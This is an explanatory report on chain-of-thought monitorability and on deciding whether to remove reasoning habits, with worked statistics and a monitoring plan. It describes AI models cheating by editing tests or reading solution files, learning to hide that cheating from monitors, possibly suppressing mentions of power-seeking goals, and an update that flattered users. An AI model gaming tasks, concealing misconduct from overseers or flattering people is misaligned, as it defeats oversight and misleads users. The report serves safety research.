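The early gains are somewhat overstated because each is the highest score reached in the first 300 steps minus the starting score. The highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the first one even if nothing has changed. This bias applies to every row, so it doesn't explain why instruction-following did best and science worst. In one of the two models, training on science made reasoning about code significantly harder to monitor.

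A later stage of instruction-following training also seemed to help. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction-following. The best g-mean² was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for copies trained without the later stage. Those copies trained for 800 steps instead of 1,200, so some of the difference could come from extra training.

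The correlation between accuracy and monitorability was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others, so a team can't use a rise in benchmark scores as evidence that the reasoning is still informative.

The rise in monitorability is also hard to interpret, because as it rose, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the reasoning when answering. Most of these evaluations plant a hint in the prompt, so a model that talks a lot about its prompt might mention the hint and score well even if its answer depends little on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues call this a possible "false sense of monitorability". They compared the score with a test that swaps the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match. The two measures agreed well for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the DeepSeek model, so both are worth running.

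### Reasoning graded by accident

A developer can train on the reasoning by accident, even after deciding not to. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the programs grading its recent models' attempts had been able to read the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning. The company discovered this by building a tool to detect such exposure and running it on past training. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the reasoning can be monitored.

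Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and assessed its evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no easily measured difference between the rewards the grader gave with and without access to the reasoning. Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the score was unaffected. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. These did not substantially change the properties under study, though all but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

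Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern the news would otherwise have caused. But it argues that the same evidence is compatible with a serious loss, if what was lost is something the model rarely writes.

Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the figure in the review is ten times higher). The average reward would hardly move, and the monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Frontier training runs are so large that 15 attempts in a million may be a lot of training. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, which Redwood Research suggests as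 a possible size, these attempts would contain about 150 million tokens.

The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule out such an effect. OpenAI compared a grader that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't see it and had slightly different prompts. If the graders without the reasoning disagree with one another 3% of the time, which Redwood Research considers plausible, the comparison couldn't distinguish a 1% change caused by the reasoning from that ordinary disagreement. A better measure, according to the review, would be the average change in reward when the grader can see the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

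OpenAI's deliberate experiments are better evidence because they measured training's effect on the reasoning itself. However, they examined properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare remarks about the model's goals might respond differently. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a 3% chance that training suppressed such remarks. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would usually still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The main loss would be early evidence of a problem with the model's goals.

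Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a larger exposure, in which a technical error let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Mythos Preview may also have inherited habits of reasoning from earlier models, because it learned partly from their transcripts. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

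Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier exposures, a much smaller error in Opus 4.6 and a miscommunication that affected Claude Opus 4. It also praises OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI's disclosure came later, so even well-informed outsiders can't tell from a released model whether its developer graded the reasoning.

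Redwood Research proposes checks that take little effort. One is to read a random sample of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a sample of 100 will include at least one such episode more than 99.9% of the time. At 1.5% the chance is 78%, and at 0.01%, roughly the scale of the smaller Opus 4.6 error, only 1%. To detect rarer exposures, a program can alter only the reasoning in many finished episodes and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is receiving the reasoning. A team should also run these checks before a training trial, or it may test two changes at once.

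### When a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep misconduct visible in it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments with Qwen3-4B, reports that penalising something only in the answer can also suppress it in the reasoning. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector. When the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer, its frequency in the reasoning could drop to zero.

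That could be a harmless change of vocabulary, so another experiment penalised content. The researchers altered a task so that the model could succeed only by cheating, for example by reading the solution from a file. A judge that saw only the model's explanation penalised the model for mentioning that it had read the file. The model's reasoning then mentioned this less too, although the model kept cheating.

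The note proposes two mechanisms. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one may generalise to the other. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning, so a chain of thought that never mentions the penalised subject makes the answer less likely to mention it. Training then reinforces that kind of reasoning because it leads to answers that avoid the penalty.

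The arithmetic of the second mechanism is simple. Like GRPO, the training method in these experiments gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

credit for every token = task reward + penalty on the answer.

Suppose an attempt earns 1 for solving the task and −1.5 for a forbidden remark in the answer. Every token gets −0.5, so training makes the reasoning less likely even though it solved the task. In the discussion below the note, one of its authors suggests separating the two:

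credit for reasoning tokens = task reward

credit for answer tokens = task reward + penalty on the answer.

The reasoning now gets 1 and the answer −0.5. This removes the direct pressure, but the reasoning and the answer still share weights, so the researchers tried using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. This sometimes preserved the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs.

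Commenters on the note gave several reasons not to expect such strong effects elsewhere. The cheat needed almost no reasoning, the model practised a single task, and a model this small may barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer. The judge's penalty also seemed to reduce task completion, since the model completed 82.6% of tasks with the penalty and 93.8% without it. But in a training run four times as long, the model completed 87% of tasks and its reasoning mentioned the file even less. The gap may therefore shrink with more training.

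A developer who wants tidier answers might penalise hedging, or remarks about being in a test, only in the text users see. Through spillover, this penalty can also change the model's reasoning, so it needs the same monitorability check as a penalty on the reasoning itself. Redwood Research guesses, from limited public evidence, that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that spillover explains more of the difference than the accidental grading does. Nobody has tested that comparison directly.

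### Length limits and length penalties

Models that think for longer are easier to monitor, so training them to be brief might make monitoring less effective. Baker and colleagues warn that penalising length could move reasoning out of the text and into the model's activations. But Xiong and colleagues found the opposite when they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths with three different limits on response length.

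| Longest response allowed in training | Maths | Code | Science | General | Average g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model with the tightest limit was the easiest to monitor, though slightly less accurate. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI varied how long finished models were allowed to think, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training. Training with a tight limit may teach a model to leave out repetition and keep what matters, whereas a finished model that has to stop early may leave out either one.

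A maximum length affects only responses that would exceed it, while a penalty on every token rewards each cut, however short the text already is. Small experiments with penalties have given conflicting results, partly because researchers count different things as disclosure. Suppose a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer. If any mention of the hint counts, shortening the reasoning may look harmful because it removes passing mentions. If the model must say that it relied on the hint, the same change may look harmless or even helpful. A developer should choose the definition that matches what the monitor needs to detect.

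If brevity does reduce monitorability, follow-up questions may recover some of it. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the new reasoning to the monitor. This generally helped, and it helped most when the original reasoning was brief. Showing the monitor only the models' replies, without the new reasoning, helped less. The results are preliminary, but the method requires extra compute only for the answers an overseer wants to investigate.

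### Comparing a monitor's performance before and after

A developer can test whether a planned change damages monitoring by running the untouched model and the trained copies from the trial on the same tasks. The test needs three things:

- tasks on which the model sometimes misbehaves
- a way to identify the misbehaviour without reading the reasoning, such as undoing the model's edits to the tests
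- the same monitor each time, with the same instructions and the same view of each run.

The independent measure matters most because, if the team identifies cheating by reading the reasoning, cheating that no longer appears there will count as good behaviour and the monitor will appear to catch everything. The monitor has to stay the same for both measurements because an upgrade could hide a decline in how much the reasoning reveals. OpenAI found that larger models were generally better monitors, as were reasoning models given more time to think.

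Suppose a team tests 1,000 runs before and after training, and undoing the edits shows which ones involved cheating.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 200 | 150 |
| Caught from actions alone | 120 (60%) | 90 (60%) |
| Caught from actions and reasoning | 190 (95%) | 105 (70%) |
| Missed with the reasoning in view | 10 | 45 |

Reasoning raised the share of cheating the monitor caught by 35 percentage points before training, but by only ten afterwards. The model now cheats less often, but more than four times as many cases get past the monitor. The share caught has dropped by 25 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. The team should also compare false alarms on clean runs, since a monitor can catch more cheating by flagging more of everything. The control copy from the trial shows how much of the loss comes from training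 in general.

The test should include varied kinds of misconduct, because a monitor can detect some kinds well and miss others entirely. Anthropic tested its training monitor on a range of realistic cheats, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them a severe issue. It did not reliably detect some cheats in which the model did only the graded part of a task, or one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. If a change to the reasoning made only those kinds of cheating harder to detect, this monitor's detection rate might not fall, because it was already missing them.

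Successful training can leave too few cases of misconduct to test whether a monitor still catches it. If only ten of 1,000 runs involve cheating after training, catching one more changes the detection rate by 10 percentage points. Guan and colleagues don't report a score for tests of outcomes with fewer than three positive cases, and for tests with planted hints they require an apparent effect on at least 10% of the problems. To get more cases, a team can use more tempting tasks or test whether the monitor can identify harmless properties, such as which method the model used to solve a problem. OpenAI says it is an open question how well results on harmless cases predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct.

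When the monitor's performance drops, the team can give the same runs to a different monitor. Baker and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can read only English and so can't follow reasoning written in French. If another monitor catches the cheating, the evidence is still in the text and the team may only need to replace the first monitor. If every monitor fails, the evidence may be gone or in a form that none of them can read.

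The team also has to avoid tuning the training until the monitor's score looks good. Anthropic says that when monitoring reveals a problem, it builds a small separate test that reproduces the problem, tries fixes against that test, and takes the training examples for the fix from a third source. The original monitoring is not used in training, so the company can still use it to check whether the fix worked. Repeating the comparison during training is also worthwhile, because an early check in the experiment by Baker and colleagues would have found only an improvement.

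Rare remarks of the kind that worry Redwood Research hardly affect an overall score, so a team has to search for them separately. If the original model makes a certain remark in one run in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 runs won't include it about 5% of the time. The team would need at least 3,000 runs after training before the remark's absence meant much. Even then, the model might have lost the goal it used to mention or only stopped mentioning it. With cheating, undoing the edits can distinguish a real improvement from a loss of evidence, but no comparable test exists for a goal the model hasn't acted on.

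## Deciding whether to remove, narrow, replace or keep the behaviour

After running these tests, a team has an estimated loss for each measure, with a margin of error. It can then remove the behaviour everywhere, narrow it to the tasks where it helps, replace it with something that serves the same function, keep it but change what users see, or leave it alone.

### From measurements to a verdict

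The team compares each loss with the largest loss it decided in advance to accept. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it, the test presumes that the changed model is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. With a limit of 2 points, a 95% interval can lead to three verdicts:

- A loss of 0.5 ± 0.8 points is acceptable, because even the worst plausible value, 1.3, is below the limit.
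- A loss of 5.0 ± 2.4 is too large, so the behaviour is load-bearing for that measure and those tasks.
- A loss of 1.2 ± 2.1 is undecided, and the team needs more questions.

The undecided interval includes zero, but *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns against taking that as evidence that two versions are alike. The limit also has to be based on how much a loss would matter, never on the results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, had to amend its plan because it had mistaken the differences its sources reported for limits they had set.

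Developers can remove the behaviour if every resulting loss is acceptable, including on hard and unfamiliar tasks. Each measure needs its own limit, because a gain for one group doesn't compensate another for its loss. OpenAI's Astra may be a case where one measure improved while another got worse. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. It also describes reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company limited this visibility to improve the model's capabilities. In 2025, developers and safety researchers had jointly asked companies to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

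When a token block and a training trial disagree, the trial usually deserves more weight because it is closer to the planned change. If the block does harm but the trial does not, the team should still check that a monitor can follow the trained model's reasoning.

Test results can also conflict with people's impressions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that did well on standard tests and that a small group of users seemed to like. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. None of the pre-release tests measured flattery, so the good scores were no evidence against the testers' unease. A team in this position should delay the release until it has a test for whatever is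 bothering the testers.

### The five options

| Option | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Remove the behaviour | Every loss is within its limit, on hard tasks too |
| Narrow it | It helps only on some tasks, and the model or its training can tell which |
| Replace it | It does useful work that something else can do as well |
| Keep it and change what users see | People object to how the reasoning looks, and its cost is acceptable |
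| Leave it alone | It is useful and no other option preserves the benefit, or it costs less than the tests would |

Narrowing has already appeared in the selective reduction of false refusals and in the probe that blocked only harmful language switches.

### When only hard tasks need it

Researchers have studied narrowing most closely for reasoning length. In the training problems for *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, so any single limit would be too loose for easy problems or too tight for hard ones. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a uniform length penalty also treats a concise response and a lucky guess alike.

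Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, made the penalty depend on difficulty. Their model attempts each problem several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Let L be the maximum length and B the width of a zone just below it. A correct response whose length l falls in that zone earns

reward = 1 − s × (l − (L − B)) ÷ B.

Correct responses below the zone earn a reward of 1. Suppose L is 16,000 tokens, B is 4,000 and a correct response takes 15,000. If every attempt succeeds, the reward is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 0.91, so the model loses little by thinking for longer. Wrong answers always get the full length penalty.

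Pardinas and colleagues trained one copy of a 15-billion-parameter model with this penalty and another with a fixed one.

| Version | AIME 2025 | Average tokens | LiveCodeBench (coding) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.3% | 16,600 | 61.4% | 14,900 |
| Fixed penalty | 71.7% | 11,100 | 67.7% | 7,000 |
| Penalty adapted to difficulty | 78.3% | 11,300 | 70.8% | 7,400 |

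The adapted penalty saved almost as many tokens as the fixed penalty and gave better accuracy. The advantage on AIME is about two of the 30 problems, and accuracy was also higher on the 315 coding problems. Accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from 10% to 22%, but the researchers had sorted problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them, so some of that rise probably reflects that model's bad luck on those problems.

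Other methods use the same idea. *PACE* (2026) reduces the penalty towards zero as the success rate falls, and *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) applies the penalty to a question only while the model is doing better on it than before. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes further and encourages longer answers on hard problems.

Adapting the reasoning budget to each problem's difficulty doesn't guarantee a worthwhile reduction in length. On AMC competition problems, *The Halt Vector* found that a uniform penalty shortened reasoning by 5.9%, more than any of its per-problem budgets. The best of those budgets shortened it by 4.5%, but its accuracy was higher, at 83.0% compared with 80.3% for the uniform penalty.

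A developer can also narrow a behaviour through product settings. At lower effort settings, Anthropic's models may skip thinking on simple queries.

### Supplying the function another way

Evidence from tools might replace some of the work that doubt expressions do, as Kim and colleagues argue. They express the benefit of a tool's result o as

H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, o),

the fall in uncertainty about the answer Y once the result joins the text so far, s. A failed test, for example, reveals a bug whether or not the model had any doubts. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether this makes expressed doubt less necessary, and they still expect doubt to prompt the model to use a tool in the first place.

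A team could take over that role by running the tests after every edit, whether or not the model asks. This helps only with errors that the tests cover. The team has to put the replacement in place before removing the behaviour, so that it can repeat the trial with the replacement switched on. The same order applies when a calibrated percentage replaces a hedge.

Reasoning that has become less useful to an overseer is harder to replace, but training can restore some of what it lost. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was. They then rewarded reasoning that was specific to the answer that followed it:

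reward = ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ its average probability after the reasoning from every attempt at the question) ÷ number of tokens in the answer.

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. Reasoning that would fit any answer gets no reward. On graduate-level science questions, this reward recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%.

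The rating doesn't measure whether a monitor catches misconduct, so the researchers also tried the method on a small coding model that had learned to hide its cheating. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, so a developer shouldn't damage the reasoning expecting to repair it later.

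### Showing users a summary

If people dislike how the reasoning looks, the developer can leave it unchanged and show them something else. Anthropic's customer guide, *Thinking*, explains that customers never receive the raw chain of thought. They get a summary or, by default on many recent models, nothing. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives that summary. The developer can tidy the displayed text without training the reasoning to be tidy. Baker and colleagues proposed this arrangement for reasoning that breaks content rules, which a company can't show to users but may want a monitor to read.

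A summary doesn't reduce the cost, because customers pay for all the hidden tokens, and it doesn't fix hedges or refusals in the answer. The raw reasoning also has to be hidden from the people who rate responses, as well as from users. Korbak and colleagues warn that seeing it could influence raters' preferences, and that training on those preferences would put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

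*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that summaries show users and outside auditors only a sanitised version of the reasoning. This is a serious problem, since a summary can omit doubts that would have led a user to check the answer. The developer can give auditors the raw text and test whether summaries keep important doubts. Summaries still seem better than training the reasoning itself to look presentable, because people with access can still read the original.

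### A worked example: "let me double-check"

Suppose a coding assistant writes "let me double-check" in its reasoning and then rereads its code. It does this on 35% of routine tasks and 70% of hard ones, which need changes to several files. The team wants to remove the habit, which would cut token use by 11%.

The rereading might catch bugs, improve the confidence figure users see with each answer, or help a monitor detect cheating. The team sets its limits in advance: a 2-point drop in accuracy, a 3-point rise in overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy), and a 5-point drop in the share of cheating the monitor detects.

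It tests 3,000 routine tasks and 1,000 hard ones. As in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), a task scores 1 if only the changed version solves it, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The average, d, is the change in accuracy. If q is the share of tasks that don't score 0, and n is the number of tasks, then

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √((q − d²) ÷ n).

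The team first blocks the phrase and its obvious substitutes, such as "let me verify". On the hard tasks, 110 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right. The net change in accuracy (d) is therefore −70 ÷ 1,000, or −7.0 points. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong (q) is 0.15, and the margin is 2.4 points. As a sham control, the team blocks an equally common neutral phrase, "let me start by". It then trains one copy of the model on examples without the original phrase and a control copy on matched examples with it.

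| Change, in percentage points | Routine tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the phrase blocked | −0.5 ± 0.8 | −7.0 ± 2.4 |
| Accuracy with the neutral phrase blocked | −0.2 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the trial copy compared with the control copy | +0.1 ± 0.7 | −5.0 ± 2.4 |
| Overconfidence of the trial copy compared with the control copy | −0.1 ± 0.8 | +7.0 ± 2.5 |

On hard tasks, accuracy falls seven points under the block, and the sham accounts for only one of them. Training without the phrase lowers accuracy by five points, so the model has learned to make up for little of the loss. The trial copy is also right less often than the control copy (61% of the time against 66%) but more confident on average (70% against 68%).

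For monitoring, the team gives both copies tasks on which they can cheat by editing the tests. Each copy cheats in 150 of 1,000 runs. The monitor catches 132 of the control copy's cheats and 129 of the trial copy's, a change of −2.0 ± 7.6 points, which is too uncertain to show whether the loss is within the limit. The team continues until it has 1,000 cheating runs from each copy. The monitor catches 880 of the control copy's and 868 of the trial copy's, a change of −1.2 ± 2.9 points, so the loss is at most about 4.1 points and within the limit. The monitor wrongly flags 4% of clean runs from both copies, and the margin of error on the difference is 0.7 points.

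The phrase is therefore load-bearing for accuracy and calibration on hard tasks, so the team can't remove it everywhere. As a replacement, the team tries running each project's tests automatically after every edit, for both copies. The trial copy's solve rate on hard tasks is now 1.2 ± 2.1 points lower than the control copy's. This result is promising but inconclusive, and if the true loss is 1.2 points, detecting it reliably would take about 7,000 hard tasks.

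The team decides to narrow the behaviour. It trains a new copy on examples that omit the phrase from routine tasks and keep it in hard ones, then compares this copy with the current assistant on new tasks.

| Change from the current assistant, in points | Result | Worst plausible value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 3,000 routine tasks | 0.0 ± 0.8 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Accuracy on 2,000 hard tasks | −0.4 ± 1.3 | −1.7 | −2 |
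| Overconfidence on the hard tasks | +0.5 ± 1.4 | +1.9 | +3 |
| Share of cheating caught | −0.8 ± 2.9 | −3.7 | −5 |

Every result is within its limit and the new copy saves 8% of tokens, most of the 11% the team wanted, so the team releases it.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A team often has to act before every result is clear. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is load-bearing, G the gain from removing it if it isn't, and C the net cost of removing it if it is. Removal is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, which means when

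p < G ÷ (G + C).

Let p be the probability that the behaviour is load-bearing, and suppose removing it would gain $20,000 if it is not. If the team removes it by changing a prompt, which it can undo within days, removing a load-bearing behaviour might cost $60,000, so removal makes sense if p is below 25%. If the team trains the behaviour away and would need two months to undo the change, the same mistake might cost $400,000, and p has to be below about 5%. A team that is still unsure should therefore start with the change that is easiest to reverse.

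This calculation also addresses the objection that "it might be load-bearing" can excuse keeping a harmful behaviour, because G should include the harm of keeping it. If an assistant refuses to answer people who need medical information, stopping that might be worth $600,000 to them and the company. With C still at $400,000, the threshold is 60%, so removal would be right even if there were a 50% chance that the behaviour was load-bearing.

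Almost any behaviour might be load-bearing, so those who want to keep one should have to provide:

- a specific function, and who would lose it
- a measure and a set of tasks, chosen before anyone sees the results
- a loss that exceeds the agreed limit and does not appear under a sham control
- a reason why narrowing or replacing the behaviour would not preserve the benefit.

Anyone who argues for keeping the behaviour because overseers need it should name the monitor that would do worse without it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that claims about monitorability should specify the type of monitor, the test procedure, the baseline and the kind of failure. There should also be a deadline, and the behaviour should be removed if a sufficiently large test has found no unacceptable loss by then.

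We would make an exception for training that acts directly on the chain of thought, because it may remove the evidence that would show the training was a mistake. There is also no good test yet for some possible losses, such as rare remarks about a model's goals. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep reasoning monitorable. Hedges and refusals in the answer don't need this extra protection, because testers can count them and check the consequences.

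### What to check after release

A team can take weeks to recognise a problem after release. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding assistant, Claude Code, because in internal tests the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, yet most kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. A team therefore can't count on users who need a behaviour to switch it back on.

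Anthropic made two other harmful changes in the weeks after this one, including the length limit described earlier. Each of the three affected different users at different times, so together they looked like inconsistent decline. Anthropic now plans gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might reduce intelligence, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Releasing one change at a time also helps, because reversing a combined update also removes its improvements.

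The team in the invented example could release its new version to 5% of users at first and set these triggers:

| What to check | When | What triggers a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard tasks | Monthly and after any further training | A loss of more than 2 points, confirmed on new tasks |
| Overconfidence on hard tasks | Monthly and after any further training | A rise of more than 3 points, confirmed on new tasks |
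| Share of cheating that the same monitor catches | After any further training | A fall of more than 5 points, confirmed on new runs |
| Share of the assistant's edits that users undo | Daily during the gradual release | A clear rise compared with users of the old version |
| How often the model double-checks, in any words | Weekly | A fall by half on hard tasks |
| Complaints that no test covers | Continuously | Several similar reports, until the team has tested for the problem |

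Further training may bring the habit back on routine tasks or remove it from hard ones, so it is important to repeat the checks afterwards. For monitoring, the team can add the public tests that Guan and colleagues released.

Triggers that are too sensitive will cause needless reversals. Kaplan cites research finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which can make random variation look like a real change. A team can avoid these reversals by setting its triggers above the variation it finds when it compares the old version with itself.

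The team should keep the old version of the model ready to restore. When OpenAI saw that its GPT-4o update was flattering users, it changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A team that wants to remove a phrase can prepare for both steps before release by writing a prompt telling the model to recheck its work on hard tasks, and by naming someone who can order the return to the old version.
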